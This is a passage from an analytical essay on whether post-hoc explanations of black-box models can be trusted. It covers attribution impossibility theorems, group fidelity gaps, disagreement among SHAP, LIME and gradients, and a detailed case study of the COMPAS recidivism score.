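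This doesn't show that explanations must be wrong, since the framework assumes that the algorithm has computed each one correctly. But it affects the most natural reply to Rudin, that an attribution can't be wrong about other inputs, because for a complex model the attribution may not tell people anything about those inputs either. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest publishing extra facts alongside the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the score can change.

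### Guessing from an attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, inferring from a positive attribution for income that a higher income would raise an applicant's score can be no better than guessing. An applicant who sees the attribution is likely to make this inference.

The family consists of attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if it has what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, so that its numbers add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference set of inputs:

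$$\sum_j \phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

It is linear if each feature's number depends only on that feature's function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant scores 0.5. If the average score is 0.3, completeness forces income's attribution to be +0.2. If the average is 0.7, the attribution must be −0.2. Neither number depends on whether the score rises or falls around this applicant's income. One can therefore choose any behaviour for the model near the applicant and still produce any attribution by changing the scores of people with very different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this construction works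 with any number of features, provided the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

Now suppose that someone has to decide between two possible behaviours, say "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls", by looking only at the attribution. Let specificity be the chance of a correct decision when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Because two models with opposite behaviour can have identical attributions, any decision procedure satisfies

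$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

Worst cases might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how often attributions mislead. For a family of simple one-feature curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time, and compared the networks' behavior with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

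Gradients have an advantage here because they depend only on what the model does at the input. For any one differentiable model, the gradient shows the effect of a small enough change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues state a stronger result, in which a single distance works for all differentiable models. That can't be right in general, because a model may be flat at exactly the applicant's income and rise steeply just above it. The same possibility also makes gradients uninformative in the framework of Günther and colleagues.

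Making a change and observing the output is a more reliable way to find out how a model responds to it. Suppose the lender guarantees that the score changes by at most one unit for each unit change in a feature. An auditor wants to know whether raising that feature by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01 or more. If it can, the guarantee implies that the score differs from its original value across at least 0.01 of that 0.05 range, or a fifth of it. Each randomly chosen test value in the range then has at least a one-in-five chance of showing a change, so eleven tests detect the effect more than 90% of the time. If the model doesn't use the feature, no test will show a change, so there are no false alarms.

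The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that the auditor varies together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the same reliability requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. A hospital or a bank can run that many on its own model very quickly, but a refused applicant cannot submit 20,000 applications. The method also needs the guarantee about how fast the score can change. Even with that guarantee, the impossibility theorem still holds for SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

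Rudin has good reason, given the theorem, to distrust two of the most popular explanation methods, but the theorem doesn't support any of the steps that lead to "explanations must be wrong". It concerns the inferences people draw from attributions, and the attributions themselves may follow the formula exactly. Repeated testing counts against the broader view that nobody can explain a black box faithfully. The auditor's finding that a feature affects the score is a post-hoc explanation, and it is true of the model however complicated the model is.

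## Whether an explanation that is sometimes wrong can be trusted

Rudin argues that people cannot trust an explanation model that is sometimes wrong, even if it is right about most inputs. If an explanation model matches the black box 90% of the time, it explains the black box most of the time, but a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the model's explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

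The argument that an explanation cannot be trusted if it is sometimes wrong assumes that nobody can find its errors or limit them. Engineers can use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, even though it fails near the speed of light, because they know where it fails. Rudin sets a stricter standard, that people cannot know whether to trust an explanation unless they know "for certain" that it is correct.

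If certainty is the standard, the theorem about anchors in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* supports Rudin. Suppose that 90% of the people who satisfy an anchor's rule get the same decision. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, the rule doesn't determine the decision for any other particular person. But someone picked at random from those who satisfy the rule still has a 90% chance of getting that decision. Those odds can be good enough for a loan broker choosing which clients to send to which lender, but not for a lender that owes a refused applicant accurate reasons.

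The last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, is weaker. A bad explanation takes away one reason to trust the black box but isn't evidence against it, and the lender can measure how well the black box predicts repayment without any explanation. The rate of agreement also limits how often the black box can be wrong. Suppose the explanation model is wrong about repayment for 15% of applicants and disagrees with the black box for 10%. The black box can only be wrong where the explanation model is wrong or where the two disagree, so it is wrong for at most 25% of applicants. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops statistical guarantees of this general kind.

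### Three ways to be wrong 10% of the time

If an explanation model matches a lender's black box on 900 of 1,000 applicants, how much the 100 mismatches matter depends on who those applicants are.

| Where the 100 errors fall | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| At random | about 90% for any large group |
| Only among the 200 self-employed applicants | 50% for them, 100% for the other 800 |
| 80 among the 200 immigrant applicants, 20 among the rest | 60% for immigrants, 97.5% for the other 800 |

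Random errors fit Rudin's description best, since nothing about an applicant indicates that the explanation might be wrong. But they are easy to find one at a time, because the lender has both models and can check whether they agree about a given applicant. Often the applicant can tell too. Someone with a stable income who has just been refused knows that "approve if income is stable" is wrong in their case. The errors that stay hidden concern other inputs, such as the same applicant with less debt, and how the black box computes its answer.

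If the explanation model makes errors only for self-employed applicants and the lender knows this, the lender can use it for everyone else. The model's overall fidelity is still 90%, but every explanation the lender gives out matches the black box.

Because the errors are concentrated among immigrants, the 90% figure overstates how reliable the explanations are for them. If the lender stopped giving immigrants explanations, it would avoid misleading them but leave them with no account of its decisions.

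Uneven errors can also misrepresent how fair the black box is. Suppose the black box approves 60% of 200 immigrants and 60% of everyone else. If the explanation model wrongly refuses 80 of the immigrants whom the black box approves, its approval rate for immigrants falls to 20%. If its 20 other errors cancel out, its rate for everyone else stays at 60%, and anyone who judges the lender by the explanation model will see a 40-point gap that isn't in the black box's decisions. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a real gap.

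### Measured differences between groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how evenly fidelity is distributed across groups. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on each of four datasets, and explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global explanation model. For each combination, they calculated how far the worst-served group's fidelity fell below the average. The table gives the results for LIME and for a small decision tree, in percentage points.

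| Prediction | Groups | LIME, neural network | LIME, logistic regression | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law student passes the bar exam | five by race | 21.4 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| Adult earns over $50,000 | two by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | two by race | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | two by sex | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the 21-point gap among law students. However, half of the datasets show almost no gap.

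The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below average. Both figures can be true only if that sex makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence in its favor because its numbers always add up to the black box's output, whether or not they help anyone understand it. Gaps appeared when SHAP used fewer features, a limit people often set to keep an explanation short.

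Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the gaps, with mixed results. Retraining LIME's linear models with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help, and in one case it made the gap substantially larger.

### When explanation methods disagree

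People who don't trust one explanation may ask for a second. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

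The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using data on defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large segments of an image mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two of the gradient-based methods, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

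It's tempting to conclude that most of these explanations must be false. But methods can also disagree because they answer different questions. Suppose a lender's score is simply

$$\text{score}=2\times(\text{years in job})+1\times(\text{savings in thousands of dollars}).$$

An applicant has two years in the job and $10,000 in savings, and the averages are five years and $8,000.

| Method | Years in job | Savings | Question it answers |
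|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | +1 | How much would one more unit add? |
| Gradient times input | +4 | +10 | How much of the score comes from this feature? |
| SHAP | −6 | +2 | How does this applicant compare with the average? |

The methods disagree about which feature matters most and about whether the applicant's time in the job helped or hurt. Yet all six numbers are correct, and the model is simple enough to understand completely. Krishna and colleagues also found that methods disagreed about logistic regression, and that they disagreed as much or more about neural networks. So disagreement alone doesn't show that a method has misrepresented the model. People are misled when they read every list as an answer to the same question, "what mattered most?"

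Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fit the participant's intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. These 12 people make up the paper's figure of 86%. The other two suggested measuring fidelity.

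*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be misleading in the same way.

### Explanations that change

Researchers also test explanations for instability, which *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines as how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation may be exactly right even if its instability makes it look untrustworthy. Suppose the small lender from earlier counts a credit history as long after ten years. An applicant with a stable income and low debt is approved whether or not their credit history is long. One month short of ten years, SHAP gives credit history −1/6 and the other two features +1/3 each. A month later, it gives all three +1/6. The explanation changes abruptly because the network treats ten years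 as a cut-off.

There is no such justification for a different explanation when neither the model nor the input has changed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times for each person on the same trained models. To estimate what a model would predict without knowing a feature, SHAP fills in values from other people in the data, and each run drew a new sample of 100 people. In one example, a model refuses someone a loan with high confidence. In one run, the top three features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they are savings, checking account status and credit history.

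Most results were less extreme. For one type of neural network, the leading feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs on two small datasets. On a larger credit dataset it did so in only 70%, and two runs for the same person produced different leading features 43% of the time. The attributions changed very little, but they were so close together that small changes reordered them. This suggests that the lender should report such features as roughly tied.

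Anyone who can run SHAP can easily measure this kind of error by running it again, but explanations that agree across runs can still be inaccurate. Replacing the random sample with a fixed set of typical cases made the runs agree much better, but on the larger credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those SHAP gave when it used all the training data.

### The attribution impossibility

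Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lenders' data often includes two features that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender trains its model twice from different random starting points, the two versions may be nearly equally accurate even though one relies more on income and the other more on the ratio.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that in this situation no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example the average size of its SHAP values. A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$. It is stable if it stays the same for every version of the model, and complete if it has no ties.

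To prove this, suppose income matters more in version $f$ and the debt ratio matters more in version $f'$. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for $f'$, which is unfaithful to $f'$. A stable ranking that puts the debt ratio first is likewise unfaithful to $f$.

If income matters more than the debt ratio in a share $p$ of the versions and less in the rest, the best fixed ranking of the two features agrees with a share equal to the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.9, it agrees with 90% of the versions. When the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method favours neither, $p$ is one half, so no fixed ranking agrees with more than half of the versions.

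The theorem concerns a family of models. For a single model, ranking the features by that model's own importance scores is both faithful and complete, and stability doesn't apply. When an applicant is refused, one particular model made the decision, so the theorem gives no reason to think an explanation of that decision is wrong.

It does not favour interpretable models either. Caraker and colleagues' most extreme case is the lasso, a method for fitting linear models that use few features, which tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. If a lender replaced its black box with a lasso model, its stated reasons for refusing loans might change every time it retrained the model.

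The theorem matters to anyone who uses a ranking of feature importance to draw conclusions about borrowers in general. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging importance over 25 or more versions of a model and reporting features as tied where the versions disagree on their order. Averaging suits general claims about borrowers, but it would be wrong for a refusal notice, because the average may not describe the model that made the decision.

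### What checking can establish

The best reply to the 90% argument is that a lender can test an explanation model on cases it kept aside when building the explanation. The test doesn't require anyone to understand the black box. If the explanation and the black box agree on 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the true fidelity is very likely between 88% and 92%. If they agree on all 1,000, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of cases.

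*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tries to identify where explanations are reliable. Its method calculates a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on instability, certifies explanations only in conditions where both limits are acceptable, and abstains elsewhere. A user of the method is then like the lender who knows that the errors fall among the self-employed. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the tested ones, or differing only to a limited extent.

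A fidelity measurement holds only for the population of inputs it was taken on. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that these inputs can differ from those used to fit the explanation. For instance, an explanation that matches the model well on LIME's altered copies of an applicant may not match it well on real people.

Fidelity is also hard to measure for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 20 of its members. If the models agree on 12 of those 20, the true fidelity for the group could be anything from about 36% to 81%. To narrow that range, the lender has to sample more people from that group specifically.

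Local explanations are harder to check, because each one applies only to its own small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an outside auditor who sees only a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations. They point out that an average error of 10% could mean that every explanation is wrong for a tenth of its region, or that a tenth of the explanations are wrong throughout. They therefore count the share of explanations whose error reaches some limit $\gamma$:

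$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\bigr].$$

Here $L(E,f,x)$ is the share of people in the region around $x$ for whom the local explanation and the black box disagree.

To estimate this, the auditor needs data on several people in the same region, and with many features there may be almost none. Suppose there are 20 independent features, and a region covers half of the population on each. It then contains about one person in a million, so the auditor would need data on about ten million people to find ten in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this problem is unavoidable for an auditor with such limited access. A bank can avoid it by making up as many applicants in the region as it likes and running its model on them. So the providers of an explanation are best able to check it, but they may not want to find errors. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of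 Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that several research groups have shown that a provider can make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of a discriminatory model.

An explanation model that closely matches a black box may still differ from it in the few cases that justified using the black box. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear explanation models to neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but missed the patterns that made it more accurate than a simple model. A few of the linear models predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

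Finally, checks on outputs can't detect an explanation that names the wrong features. If home ownership and stable income always go together, as in the earlier example, no number of held-out cases will distinguish the home-ownership rule from the income rule. To tell them apart, the lender would have to test the model on a made-up applicant who rents but has a stable income.

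## What drives the COMPAS recidivism score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that the US company Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells to courts, jails and parole boards. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants received higher scores than comparable white defendants. Rudin considers that analysis a prominent example of an unfaithful explanation model. Other researchers have since studied the same records without seeing the formula, and they reached conflicting conclusions about what the score depends on.

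### The score and the Broward County data

COMPAS includes a general score for the risk of any new offence within two years and a separate score for violent offences. Its inputs come from a questionnaire of up to 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* acknowledged. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the items help staff assess people's needs and play no part in the risk score.

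The software turns the relevant answers into a raw score and then into a number from 1 to 10. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the formula for the violent score from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. With numbered weights, it is

$$\text{raw score}=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,V+w_4\,E+w_5\,N.$$

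$V$ is the subscale for history of violence, $E$ for vocation and education, and $N$ for history of noncompliance. Each is based on several questionnaire items. The general score also uses the two ages, but its subscales are criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse. Northpointe has not published the weights or how it calculates the subscales.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data behind nearly every later analysis. Reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

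The public records include age, sex, race, prior offences, the current charge and later arrests, but not the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues could work out only four of the 26 items used in the general score's subscales from these records, and 11 of the 26 used for the violent score. They had none of the items on jobs and education, which both scores use.

### ProPublica's regression

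ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether a person's general score was medium or high (5 to 10) or low (1 to 4). The table gives some of the coefficients, which are the amounts that features add to the logarithm of the odds:

| Feature | Coefficient | Does the score use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than 25 (compared with 25–45) | 1.308 | Yes, it uses age |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | Yes, in some form |
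| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | Race is not on the questionnaire |
| Current charge is a misdemeanour | −0.311 | No, according to Rudin and colleagues |
| New offence in the next two years | 0.686 | No, it had not happened yet |

ProPublica concluded from the coefficient for race that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features. This figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later offence. The regression gives him a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. For the same man under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, so the black defendant is only 27% more likely to get a higher score. ProPublica's corresponding figure for the violent score was 77%.

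ProPublica's main article said this test had "isolated the effect of race". ProPublica's later *Technical Response to Northpointe* more cautiously described a search for "a possible relationship" between race and high scores, and a gap that the other recorded factors couldn't explain. Such a gap can exist whether or not the formula uses race. To isolate an effect of race, ProPublica would have needed to know that nothing else explained the gap.

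The last two rows of the table show why a coefficient is poor evidence about the formula. Reoffending in the next two years has a larger coefficient than race, even though nobody could have entered it into the software. This is probably because it is related to answers missing from the records, such as those about jobs and drug use. The coefficient for race could arise in the same way.

### A rule that cites race

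Rudin makes this point with an imaginary recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, a fairly accurate explanation model could consist of the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black."

Suppose a model predicts a new arrest for anyone with at least three prior arrests. Half of the defendants are black and half are white, and 90% of the black defendants but only 10% of the white defendants have that many arrests. (Real correlations are much weaker.) Then the rule "predict a new arrest if the defendant is black" agrees with the model on 90% of people, even though the model doesn't use race. Someone with access to the model could discover this by changing only a defendant's race and seeing that the prediction stays the same, but ProPublica could not run such a test on COMPAS.

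Like the model in Rudin's example, COMPAS doesn't ask about race. But its formula might still give a black defendant a higher score than a white defendant of the same age with the same criminal record, because their answers about work or education differ. Rudin's example rules this out by assuming that the model uses only age and criminal history. How much those other answers affect the score is the main thing outsiders don't know about COMPAS.

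### Error rates are a separate question

ProPublica also compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received medium or high scores. Among those who did, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received low scores. Anyone with the scores and arrest records can calculate these figures without an explanation model.

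Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for black and white defendants. Using 5,278 of the same defendants, they predicted rearrest from age, sex, race and the COMPAS score. The odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants before they included the score, but the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant once they did. Police rearrested 73% of white defendants and 75% of black defendants in the high-risk category.

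Both sets of figures can be right. In these data, 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If a given score means about the same risk for everyone, the group that is rearrested more often will have more people with high scores, including more who are never rearrested. Deciding which kind of fairness matters more is a value judgment.

Neither result shows what is in the formula. The regressions by Flores and colleagues predict rearrest, so their coefficients don't show how COMPAS calculates a score. Rudin suggests that the misleading use of race was "possibly the main flaw" these criminologists found in ProPublica's work, but their stated objections are different. They object that ProPublica used later offences to predict an earlier score, merged the medium and high categories, and treated a difference in average scores as bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*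 also alleged "misspecified regression models".

The error rates can't show whether the formula uses race either, since Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker went further and argued that a faulty regression also invalidates the comparison of error rates. They reasoned that ProPublica must have thought age and criminal history were relevant to fairness, because it controlled for them in the regression. This may show that ProPublica was inconsistent, but the gap in error rates exists whatever drives the score.

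### Reading the formula from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and studied the lower edge of the plot, rather than looking for the model that best fits all the scores. According to the guide, current age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one and whose other answers all indicate the least risk. Only the age terms affect such a person's score, so if the guide's formula is literally correct, the lower edge must be a straight line.

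The edge bends, falling less steeply at older ages. For the general score, each additional year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.033 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that. The violent score falls by 0.205 a year up to age 22 but only 0.026 a year after 48. Rudin and colleagues estimated these slopes from 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent score, after removing a few whose ages looked wrong.

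This method has an advantage over ordinary regression because missing answers can push people above the edge without shifting it, as long as someone of each age has the least risky answers. Rudin and colleagues could check this condition for criminal history but not for jobs, education or drug use, and it might well fail for young people. If hardly any 19-year-olds have the job history that earns the lowest subscale score, the edge will be too high at that age and will look steep even if the age term is a straight line. Rudin and colleagues concede that a formula linear in age could still produce scores with a bent edge.

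A nonlinear age term would affect ProPublica's result because the regression sorted defendants into three age groups and ignored age differences within each group. Between ages 25 and 45, the estimated age term of the general score falls by almost 0.9 points. Suppose the black defendants in this group were all 30 and the white defendants all 35. The age term would then be about 0.25 points higher for the black defendants, and this difference would appear as an effect of race in a regression that used only age groups.

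The 2018 preprint incorrectly described this flaw as an assumption by ProPublica that the score changes linearly with age. ProPublica had not assumed this, as anyone could check in the code it had released. The published version refers to the three age groups instead.

### Scores with the age term removed

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the estimated age term and tried to predict the rest of the score from age at first arrest and criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in points on the raw score.

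| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduces the error by only 2–3%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. They add that for every model that used race, they found an almost equally accurate one that didn't, so it isn't clear that race affects the score at all.

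The improvement is small, but it appears in all eight comparisons, and a small reduction in error can correspond to a noticeable gap. About half of ProPublica's sample is black. If race is coded only as black or not black, a rough calculation from the linear model's improvement for the general score implies a gap of at least 0.22 points between the two groups among people with the same recorded history. For a defendant under 33, being four years younger raises the score by about the same amount. So correcting the age term doesn't seem to remove the racial gap, although the gap may come entirely from answers missing from the records.

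Rudin and colleagues are right that ProPublica's accurate model with race didn't prove that the COMPAS score depends on race, but an equally accurate model without race doesn't rule out that dependence. If race is correlated with other features, those features can partly substitute for it, so a model can be accurate without using race even when the true formula uses it.

### The developer's answer

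Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to the paper in 2020. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker quote them as calling the guide's formula "a clearly informal description" and saying that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the software may well transform age before weighting it, as they had conjectured. The reply suggests this but does not confirm it.

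Some readers take the formula literally. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), for example, still presents the violent recidivism score as a simple weighted sum of the five variables in the guide.

Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. The original paper had found that the score depended surprisingly little on criminal history. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer lower edge appeared, and they now thought they might be able to recover the dependence on criminal history from cleaner data. The original finding was therefore at least partly due to wrongly assuming that COMPAS counts charges.

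A third objection concerned the test of whether anything besides the estimated age term depended on age. The test's models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest.

Their account of COMPAS is itself a post-hoc explanation, inferred from the scores and the guide, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. Rudin's standard of certainty seems too strict here, because it implies that nobody should trust this account. The account is useful because it is partial and its assumptions are explicit, and the developer's reply supported one part and led to a correction of another. It provides much stronger evidence about the shape of the age term than about the role of race.

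### How far good models can differ

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained one readable model to imitate the COMPAS score and another to predict actual reoffending, then looked for differences between the two. Both were additive models, in which each feature contributes a curve of any shape, so they could capture a nonlinear effect of age. Rudin and colleagues think this was probably the right form. They object that the model had only ProPublica's features, and that if age is correlated with answers missing from that data, the curve for age will include part of those answers' influence. Tan and colleagues' own test for missing features indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked some that COMPAS uses.

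Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, don't try to choose a single model. They first measure how much a model $g$ relies on a feature $j$ by scrambling that feature, so that each person gets a value unrelated to their other features:

$$\text{reliance}_j(g)=\frac{\text{error of } g \text{ with feature } j \text{ scrambled}}{\text{error of } g}.$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set, the models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

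In the example with three prior arrests, the race rule disagreed with the model on 10% of people. If race is scrambled, the rule is no better than a coin toss and disagrees on 50%, five times as many, so its reliance on race is 5. Now suppose the public records are wrong for 10% of people about whether they have three prior arrests. A rule based on recorded arrests then also disagrees with the model on 10% of people, but its reliance on race is 1, because scrambling race doesn't change its predictions. The two rules fit equally well, so reliance on race among good models ranges from 1 to at least 5. An analyst who reported only one of the rules would make the result look more certain than it is.

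Rudin and colleagues describe Fisher and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS as a search, among all models that approximate the score well, for those that depend most and least on race. The resulting range is less misleading than a single coefficient, but it covers only models built from the recorded features. If COMPAS relies heavily on answers about jobs and education, the real formula isn't among the models compared.

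Recent analyses of the Broward County data have the same limitation. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) models the score using race, sex, age, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) trains a random forest to predict who gets a high score, then explains the forest. For one white man, the main reason for the forest's prediction was the combination of his youth and his number of prior offences.

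This can be consistent with the finding by Rudin and colleagues that age and criminal history contribute separately. Suppose that youth adds two points, a long record adds two points, and a high score starts at three. A person then needs both factors to get a high score, so an analysis of who gets one finds a combination, even though the formula only adds.

Some work on the COMPAS dataset studies reoffending rather than the score. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, find that age explains more of the variation in reoffending than race or sex does. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) does examine the scores, and could not establish that they predict reoffending better than they predict youth. The same was true of a logistic regression that the researchers built without race as an input. The result for the scores fits the one point on which nearly all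 analyses of them agree, that age matters a great deal.

### What disclosure would settle

Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, the formula would be easy to follow, and COMPAS would be a black box only because the formula is secret. The dispute over what drives its score would then be weak evidence that explanations of complicated models must be wrong. The explanations conflict because the analysts lacked most of the inputs and could not run the software. If the raw score is additive, an auditor with access to the software could recover the formula by changing one questionnaire answer at a time.

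In *Flores v. Stanford*, New York prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the state's parole commissioners, who they said relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treats youth. One prisoner, convicted at 13, had a high risk score for felony violence at 26. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for the general and violent scores, along with the data behind them. Northpointe tried to keep this material from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, arguing that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The court rejected the request in 2021, but a confidentiality order still barred Rudin from publishing the material.

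In 2020 Rudin and colleagues wrote that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect it without secrecy. Such openness is unusual, and Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that AI-related cases often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are hidden in proprietary models and databases. COMPAS is still used, for example at the jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

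Publishing the formula would show how the software transforms age, how much weight each subscale has and whether race enters directly. To explain the racial gap in Broward County, researchers would also need the defendants' questionnaire answers, so that they could calculate how much of the gap comes from criminal records and how much from answers to questions such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. The formula would not settle whether a court should hold such answers against a defendant.

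## False explanations that still give understanding

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false, such as a surface without friction or an infinitely large population. Philosophers call these deliberate falsehoods idealizations. The main philosophical reply to Rudin is that if idealizations help people understand the world, an explanation that misrepresents a black box might still help people understand it. This reply is compatible with the explanations being wrong.

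### The rationalization objection

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations are unlikely to improve doctors' understanding, because the reasons they give may not be the actual reasons for the black box's output. Doctors who read them get only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

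The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection, and in 2022 reconstructed what Fleisher considers its best version:

1. An explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It is also imperfectly faithful, because its predictions sometimes differ from the black box's.
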